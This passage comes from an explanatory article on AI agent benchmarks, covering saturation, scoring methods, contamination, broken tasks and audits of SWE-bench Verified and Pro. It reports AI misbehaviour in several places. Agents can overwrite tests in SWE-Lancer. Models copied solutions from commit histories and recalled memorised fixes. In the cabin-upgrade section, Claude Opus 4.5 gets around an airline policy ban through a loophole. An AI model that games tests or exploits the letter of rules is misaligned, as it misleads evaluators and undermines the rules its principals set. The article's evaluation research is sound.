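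They compared three ways of scoring each run: pass or fail, partial credit that stops at the reference, and credit that continues above it. The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten models (or all seven, for SWE-fficiency).

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
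| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's timed tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

Giving models credit for results beyond the reference produced more tiers than pass/fail scoring on two benchmarks, the same number on a third and fewer on a fourth. It helped most on ALE-Bench, where pass/fail scoring no longer separated the models. ALE-Bench has only 40 tasks, so the third tier is uncertain, but the models split into at least two tiers in 99.6% of resamples. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already worked, and a few extreme values in the competition scores made the finer measure noisier. A continuous score alone isn't enough to separate models. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it averages results in a way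 that lets failed tasks dominate, and it put all seven models in one tier.

ALE-Bench has a continuous official score, so it is not a saturated pass/fail benchmark, but the re-scoring shows that pass/fail grading could have saturated it. It is harder to tell whether finer grading can undo saturation in a benchmark that already uses pass/fail. Dong and colleagues ran a small experiment on this question with Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the runtime, compares it with a threshold and then discards the measurement.

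They changed 13 such tests to print the measured value and ran four models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on passes. On a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude and 1.3 times for the other two, the same as the reference solution. Across all 13 tasks, however, the finer score separated only one of the three tied pairs, and it no longer separated that pair when only passing runs were compared. The differences on individual tasks are therefore more convincing than the new ranking.

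### The log-ratio score

For quantities such as runtime, Dong and colleagues propose scoring each run as

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the agent's result, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference, such as an expert's solution. G is 1 if the run passes a strict check that the result is valid, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average of s over tasks.

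Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at baseline and an expert has reduced that to 25. An agent that reduces it to 50 seconds scores log(0.5) / log(0.25) = 0.5. Matching the expert scores 1, and reaching 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. Each halving of the runtime adds half a point, even beyond the expert's level.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it has to be a function f of the ratio x = J / J_base. Successive improvements should also add up, so that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that satisfy the second requirement are multiples of log x. A linear score would let a few tasks dominate. On ALE-Bench, 79% of the linear score came from the top 5% of tasks, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

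The upper limit of 3 is a convention that prevents inflated scores on tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline. On those tasks the denominator is close to zero, so a modest improvement produces an enormous score. Without the limit, one SWE-fficiency task, where the expert's speedup was only 1.001 times, would have accounted for a third of the total. The limit affected just 4% of runs on ALE-Bench.

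### Finer grading or harder tasks

The usual response to saturation is to make the benchmark harder. Dong and colleagues tested a limited version of this by raising the pass mark on ALE-Bench without changing the tasks. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later. A pass mark at the contest winner's level split the later top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task. A pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models put the later top ten back into a single tier. The log-ratio score split the earlier top ten into two tiers and the later top ten into three.

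Item information explains the pattern. A pass mark is informative only about agents that could reasonably either pass or fail. Raising the mark shifts this range toward stronger agents but doesn't widen it. A graded score works like several pass marks on the same task, so at least one is likely to be informative about any given agent. Using six pass marks per task gave the same numbers of tiers as the log-ratio.

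This is a good argument against raising the standard for success on fixed tasks, but a weaker one against writing harder tasks. A real new version adds material that the experiment did not simulate, and the comparison of earlier and later models rests on ALE-Bench alone. Finer grading also requires a quantity worth improving. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tests, but in none of the 20 to 30 tasks they sampled from each of SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Mia Li's flight booking, for example, is either correct or incorrect. Once agents reliably succeed on tasks like hers, a benchmark needs harder requests to separate them by ability. Reporting cost separately can still help a buyer choose among them. Median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four of the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

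Finer grading is the better choice where agents keep improving on a measurable result and the reference is well below the best possible result. It also keeps old and new results comparable, which new versions often don't. In 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their flagship models, Dong and colleagues could compare only a third of the agent results with those of the same company's previous flagship. Harder tasks may also stay difficult for only a short time. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. By November 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts on 89 of them.

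### Optimising against a fixed target

Scores on language and vision benchmarks were flattening out well before agents became common. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 benchmarks and sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460 curves, scores rose fairly steadily. In 378, they neared their final level early and then gained little, and in 241, they stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

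Ott and colleagues suggest three reasons a benchmark's score curve might flatten: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached its ceiling. The shape of the curve doesn't show which one applies, and few of the benchmarks had a documented ceiling. Their data also captured only about a third of record results, so some flat stretches may be due to missing data.

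Newer models may be missing from the SWE-bench leaderboard because developers have lost interest in it. The entries that Liu and colleagues downloaded in July 2026 dated from 2023 to 2025, and Dong and colleagues found no flagship model report after April 2026 that included SWE-bench Verified. A tie among the ten best entries therefore doesn't show that the benchmark would fail to separate today's best models.

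Ott and colleagues also warn that near the ceiling, progress comes increasingly from fitting the quirks of a benchmark. This can happen even if no model trains on the test tasks. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 100 tasks and reports the best score. If every version has a true pass rate of 80% and their successes are independent, the best will score about 87% on average. Versions of one agent usually pass many of the same tasks, so the real inflation would be smaller. Tuning can also narrow the gaps between developers, because a team that trails has more failed tasks to study and fix than the leader.

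Keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores. A leaderboard can limit the damage by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that with a single score and this rule, the number of test tasks needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The paper proves that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports many criteria and users can weight them as they like. In the worst case, the number of tasks needed then grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would double the number of tasks needed under logarithmic growth and multiply it by ten under square-root growth.

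Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the programs. When the feedback consisted only of new overall records, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the feedback included the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one leaderboard and 32,768 on the others, so it shows what is possible, not what developers normally do. Publishing detailed results makes comparisons between systems more precise, but it can also make this kind of attack more effective.

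Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Researchers have rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by the original procedure, and the ranking of models hardly changed. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. But these tests each had one main score, and Allouah and Duchi caution that the results may not carry over to leaderboards with several main scores. Scores can also be inflated even when the ranking is stable, if every developer has tuned on the test. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), no earlier study had isolated that situation.

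### When the test tasks leak

Contamination can produce the same high scores, but it leaves different evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes calling it "benchmaxxing" to tune towards a benchmark without using its test examples, and "benchleaking" to train on them. Either could explain a drop in scores on altered tasks, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a model reproducing test material it wasn't shown during the evaluation.

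In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, an agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden test checks them. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the test. A musician could guess sensible ranges, so this example isn't conclusive, but the comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on 1. When asked to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6. A language model decided what counted as a hidden rule, so some of these cases may be errors.

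The evidence is more direct for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. After answering a question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in the test, including their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked example marked wrong. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among four models. This drop overstates the effect of contamination, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

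Comparing scores on older and newer tasks is a weaker check for contamination. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if contamination explained the SWE-bench results, agents should do better on older tasks, and they found no detectable relationship between task age and performance. But all 500 tasks were public by August 2024, when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, so a model trained in 2025 could have seen the newest tasks as easily as the oldest.

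### Checking for mastery with fresh tasks

The leading agents may also be tied near 100% because they can all do the work. As with MATH-500, evaluators can check this by testing the agents on new tasks, created after the models finished training but by the same procedure and at the same difficulty as the old ones. The agents should keep the same harness, so that only the tasks change.

Scores can fall on the new set because its tasks are harder, even without overfitting. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, absolute accuracy shifted but the ranking stayed the same. A control group can help separate these explanations. If people, or a model trained before the original benchmark appeared, do equally well on both sets, the sets are probably equally hard, and a fall in the leading agents' scores points to tuning or contamination. If the control group's scores fall as much as the leading agents' scores,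 the new tasks are harder. If neither group's scores change, mastery is the best explanation for the leading agents' high scores.

The fresh set also has to be large enough to reveal a drop in scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, evaluators would need about 430 old tasks and 430 new ones. Detecting a fall from 84% to 68% would take only about 110 of each. Finding no significant drop on 50 fresh tasks is therefore weak evidence of mastery.

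Even a large set of new tasks measures only how well an agent performs on tasks of that kind. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes fitting one particular test set from fitting the narrow type of data it contains. A developer could generate thousands of practice tasks in a benchmark's style, and an agent trained on them would pass new tasks in that style too, but it might still fail when the requirements change.

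MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks to test whether models have overfitted to the originals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting. But the two models fell by similar amounts, which would also happen if the changes had simply made the tasks harder, and the comparison had no control group.

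## When a task is unfair to the system taking it

Scores can also level off because correct work is marked wrong on some of the remaining tasks. However capable an agent is, it can't reliably pass such a task, yet its failures look the same as failures on a hard one. A task is fair if its instructions state what is required, an agent can complete it with the means given, and the grader credits every correct result.

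### Hidden requirements, impossible tasks and strict graders

A task breaks the first condition when the grader checks for something the agent could not have known. Anthropic's developer guide describes a fault of this kind in Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a working script and still fail. In a fair task, a competent person with the same materials should be able to work out what the grader checks for. Some requirements can go unstated, because an agent in a software project can learn many conventions from the surrounding code.

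The second condition fails when necessary software is missing, the machine has too little memory, or a website has changed since the benchmark came out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the research group runs that benchmark, reports that the group excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Typical problems include tests that need internet access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating.

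*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found such faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, some caused by changes to outside software after the benchmark's release. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the repaired version has no unsolved tasks.

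The third condition fails when several results are correct and the grader accepts only some of them. The answer key for Mia Li's trip to Seattle lists one booking, which is fair because one suitable flight was cheaper than all the others. If two had tied for the lowest price, the grader would have failed every agent that booked the one missing from the key.

One defect can violate two conditions. If the tests require a file path that the task doesn't state, the task has an unstated requirement, and the grader rejects correct scripts saved elsewhere. Maintainers can fix this by stating the path in the task or by letting the tests accept the script at any location.

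Anthropic recommends checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on whether a result passes, and that each task has a reference solution that passes all its graders. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability. These checks miss some faults. A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but the tests were often written around that solution, so its passing is little evidence that they would accept a different correct one. And if the tests reject half of all correct solutions, some attempts will still pass, so the task will look like an ordinary hard one.

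### The agent that did nothing

Graders also make the opposite mistake of giving credit for work an agent hasn't done. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) ran τ-bench on an agent that only returns empty responses. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

In 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses and leaves the records unchanged. The grader compares only the records, so an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks and scores 38%. It passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its score on pass^8, τ-bench's measure of reliability over eight attempts, is also 38%.

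Tasks like these belong in the benchmark because an airline needs an agent that can refuse. The fault is in the grader, which can't distinguish a refusal from silence. The grader could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the change isn't possible.

The 38% overestimate of performance that Zhu and colleagues describe applies to an agent with no ability at all. An agent that reads the policy and refuses a forbidden request has earned its pass, and one that gives in to the customer fails. For ordinary agents, the scale is misleading. An agent that scores 50% may have correctly refused 19 forbidden requests but completed only 6 of the 31 tasks that require a change to the records. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others would help readers see this.

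Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists grading or specification faults in 24 of the airline set's 50 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found another shortcut in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. In these tasks, the grader searches the agent's messages for text copied from the database, so an agent passes if it recites the entire database to the customer.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wanted to help developers find such faults before release. They examined 17 benchmarks that had won academic awards or that leading AI companies use, along with published reports of errors, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two links that a sound benchmark needs:

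agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader reports success

Each double arrow means one side holds exactly when the other does. Zhu and colleagues call the link between ability and completion "task validity", and the link between completion and the grader's report "outcome validity". An unfair task breaks the chain from left to right, because an able agent ends up with a failure, and the do-nothing agent breaks it from right to left.

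The checklist's ten items on task validity cover the tools, the environment and the set-up. Developers should specify the software versions the agent must use, watch for limits on outside services, clear anything left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. They should also write a program that solves each task automatically, and investigate odd results from trial runs, such as failure on easy tasks, which suggests that those tasks are impossible, or success on only the hard ones, which suggests a shortcut.

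The items on outcome validity depend on how the grader works. A grader that searches for text should accept different wordings of the same answer, recognize negation, and not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. A grader that compares records should accept every final state a correct agent could produce, and should also check records the agent had no reason to change, so that it can detect damage. Developers who use an AI judge should first measure how often it agrees with people. A third part of the checklist covers the reporting of statistical uncertainty, known weaknesses and the scores of trivial agents.

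When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers didn't acknowledge. These totals are a poorer guide to severity than the measured effects, because a fault that affects a few tasks counts as much as one that makes every score meaningless.

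| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests, even inside a password-protected archive | An agent could score 100% with no job done |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant additions, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
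| OSWorld (the tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could get by cheating, while the KernelBench figure comes from programs that an AI system had already produced. The OSWorld loss is probably close to the worst case, since 13 of 46 tasks is 28% and an agent would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

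Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications through real security flaws. In one kind of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query so that the database pauses only if some condition is true. The agent can then extract secrets one yes-or-no answer at a time by timing the replies. The grader only searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This had inflated the success rate by 32.5 points.

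In another attack, the agent must make the web application contact a forbidden server. Trial agents succeeded suspiciously often because they could contact the server themselves from the same network. Blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10 points. In a benchmark of dangerous abilities, errors this large could make a model appear far more capable of real attacks than it is.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

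SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. The original benchmark, released in 2023, took reported bugs from twelve open-source Python projects and graded agents with the tests the projects' developers had written for their own fixes. Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, and some bug reports were too vague to show what a fix had to do. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

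By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether flaws in the benchmark were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

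The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which pass only solutions written in one particular way. One such task concerns pyreverse, a tool in the Pylint project that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The bug report describes how the tool ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the bug report never mentions that name. An agent that repairs pyreverse without a function of that name therefore fails with an import error before the tests check its work.

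Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour the task doesn't ask for. For example, the `nthroot_mod` function in the SymPy mathematics library finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the bug report in one task, it misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. But SymPy's developers had fixed this and two other reported problems in a single change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described in the task but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had various other faults.

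The audit also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django web framework, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning on this task included the statement that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it seems to have recalled from Django's release notes.

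OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized from the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out memorized details. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change from another task, along with a code comment, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

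These examples show that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each one remembered. Remembering the fix saves effort on a fair task, but when tests are as narrow as those in the Pylint task, remembering one function name may decide whether a model passes. Two models that program equally well can therefore get different scores because one has seen the project's later code.

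OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than skill. It stopped reporting its own scores, advised other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

### Calculating the attainable ceiling

The 59.4% figure isn't the fault rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. To estimate the ceiling for all 500 tasks, take the faulty tasks away from the total:

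0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 ≈ 84%

If this is right, a system can score above 84% only through luck or prior knowledge of hidden requirements. The best score in February 2026, 80.9%, was then about 3 points below the ceiling, so the benchmark was much closer to saturation than the 19-point gap to 100% suggested.

The calculation assumes that the 82 faulty tasks reject every correct solution. OpenAI's wording is softer, since it says that narrow tests reject many correct solutions, not all of them. A programmer might happen to call the new Pylint function `get_annotation`. If a correct solver has a chance q of passing each faulty task, its expected score is

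(418 + 82q) / 500

which is about 88% for q = 0.25 and 92% for q = 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. o3 passed them consistently, so they can't reject every solution, but some may have hidden requirements that o3 remembered or guessed, which would lower the ceiling for a solver without that knowledge. Finally, the calculation assumes the reviewers judged correctly. Epoch earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, which gives a ceiling of 90 to 95%, but it now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed".

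Leaderboard results show that 84% can't be a strict limit. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best entries all failed the same 51 tasks, so each of the other 449 was solved by at least one entry. Only 418 tasks lie outside OpenAI's faulty group, so the ten entries together must have passed at least 31 faulty tasks, though no single entry necessarily passed that many. (GPT-5.2's total was also 31, by coincidence.) A score below 84% can also include passes on faulty tasks. An agent at 80.9% that had passed 31 of them would have solved only about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, and could still improve on the rest.

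Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in April as the company's most capable model, is a harder test of the estimate. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one commenter had thought the benchmark clearly saturated well below 100% and hadn't been sure such a score was possible. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones, or 63%.

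Contamination is an obvious explanation, and Anthropic looked for it. *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that a Claude model estimated the likelihood that each solution came from memory. It gave weight to copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. *Section 6*, from the same notes, reports that the tested model kept its advantage however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect tasks. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised whole fixes. But an agent needs to know only one name to pass the Pylint tests, and a search for copied code could easily miss a single remembered name.

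The model may also be very good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or the reviewers may have called too many tasks impossible. Weak tests could explain some of the passes as well. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks (about 26) with incorrect fixes. The 84% estimate is therefore best read as the score of a correct programmer who never guesses a hidden requirement, not as a maximum for every agent.

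### SWE-bench Pro fails its own audits

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than its predecessor, but its makers also collected them automatically from the history of software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted a day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault in the tests was leniency. For example, one task requires a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one.

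Another task has a test that passes only wrong code. The Flipt project had a bug that made its "is not one of" check behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied the project's tests from before the developers noticed the bug, so an agent that implements the check correctly fails. A commenter who later audited the full set of tasks found that between 15% and 24% were unsolvable.

In May 2026, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, compared its own benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, while DeepSWE's rejected 1.1% and accepted 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in this result,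 the judge can make mistakes, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But the other audits point in the same direction.

Errors like these also make agents harder to tell apart. Write p for the share of tasks an agent really solves, r for the share of correct solutions the grader rejects and w for the share of wrong ones it accepts. The agent's expected score is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

and the expected gap between two agents is

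s₁ − s₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r − w)

With Datacurve's figures, 1 − r − w is 0.675, so a true difference of 10 points appears as less than 7. A perfect agent scores 76%. Faulty grading can therefore cause some of the bunching at the top of a leaderboard. The formula assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every agent, which is doubtful if some have memorized the hidden requirements.

In July, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five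 engineers examined each flagged task, which gave 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and it retracted its recommendation.

The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, misleading prompts, and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers and agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults among the other 445.

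Tests with low coverage don't stop a correct agent from passing, so the ceiling is higher than the 70% left after subtracting 30% from 100%. Apart from these, the agents' review found about 170 tasks that could reject correct work, which puts the ceiling near 77%. The engineers' review puts it at about 75%, and Datacurve's error rates imply 76%. All three are lower than the 80.3% that the best model had scored. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass at least 26 tasks flagged as unfair in the agents' review.

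Some of those passes may be lucky or well-informed guesses, and others may come from copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes. The US standards agency NIST describes the same behaviour on SWE-bench Verified and mentions researchers who make tasks impossible on purpose. An honest agent can't pass such a task, so every pass is a sign of cheating. Faulty tasks can accidentally provide the same sign, as they did for OpenAI when GPT-5.2 had 31 unexpected passes.

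To use them that way, outsiders would need to know which tasks are faulty. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not the verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone or check the reviewers' decisions. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

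### The cabin upgrade

A case from τ²-bench is harder to judge than the Pylint task, where nearly any programmer would agree that the grader is wrong. The airline's policy forbids changes to the flights in a basic economy booking, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse them. But the policy also allows passengers in every class, including basic economy, to change cabin, and passengers in higher classes to change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the customer to economy and then changed the flights, which the grader recorded as a failure.

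Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a second route, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one on the dates the customer wanted. In its reasoning, the model had commented on customers' distress, for instance when one needed to change travel dates after a death in the family. Nobody had told it to look for loopholes, and the behaviour appeared in several versions of the model during training.

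There is a good case for the model. Its instructions were to follow the policy, and the policy allowed each step it took. The customer also paid the airline for the upgrade. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, thinks the model behaved well unless someone had told it to follow the spirit of the rules, and recalls human agents doing the same for him in exactly this situation. An airline that dislikes the result can rewrite its policy. The example that introduced τ-bench in 2024 shows an agent offering to cancel a recent basic economy booking and make a new one because the ticket can't be changed, so the benchmark's designers evidently didn't think every indirect route was wrong.

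The case for the grader starts with the rule's purpose. Basic economy is cheap because it is inflexible, and a ban has little effect if any passenger can get around it in two steps. The policy allows cabin changes for passengers who keep the same flights, and this customer wanted different ones, a fact that appears in the model's reasoning. According to the system card, the model sometimes also considered moving the customer back down afterwards. That is harder to defend, because the upgrade would then serve only to get around the ban. A manager would soon object if an employee did this for every caller. Mowshowitz put the question to three competing models, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and all three answers favored the airline.

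Anthropic's own publications support both views. Its developer guide says that the model found a better solution for the user, while the system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The launch post acknowledges that in other settings, a clever way around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or a score in a way its designers didn't intend.

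Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This task fails because informed readers of the same policy reach opposite verdicts, which makes it unfair even if the airline's reading is the more natural one. Unusually, it also penalises agents for finding more options, since a weaker agent that missed the upgrade would have refused and passed. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on it, and 87.8% after Anthropic corrected this and other faults.

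Anthropic also changed the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This is strong evidence that the original failures didn't come from an inability to follow the rule. It doesn't settle who was right under the old wording, or show how the model would treat the next policy with a gap in it, and companies can't foresee every gap.

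To test whether an agent follows clear rules, an evaluator should therefore use the explicit policy. Whether the agent respects the evident purpose of unclear rules should be tested separately, with cases where people agree on that purpose. NIST makes a similar distinction. It counts shortcuts in an evaluation as cheating whether or not the model should have known better, and treats a model's willingness to break the spirit of its instructions as a separate, important question.

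## When a comparison between systems is unfair

A benchmark whose tasks are all sound can still rank systems wrongly. One agent may have had more steps, a better prompt or a grader that checked more of its runs, yet a leaderboard lists its score in the same column as the other agents' scores.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) recalculated parts of two public leaderboards, τ²-bench's and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from their published records, without running any agents. Princeton researchers built HAL to test agents with shared software and make the records public. Liu found four errors, all of which had produced believable numbers.

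### A grader that skipped half the runs

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose answer key involves looking up or changing records, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

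But τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated user sends a stop signal, as Mia Li's did. The Generalist often finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited. The simulated user usually didn't reply with a stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

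The gap closed when Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions in the airline environment and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded runs. The table shows pass rates on the 41 tasks with every run graded, next to the Generalist's published rates. The bottom row is a simple average of the nine models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
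| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Average | 39% | 25% | 39% |

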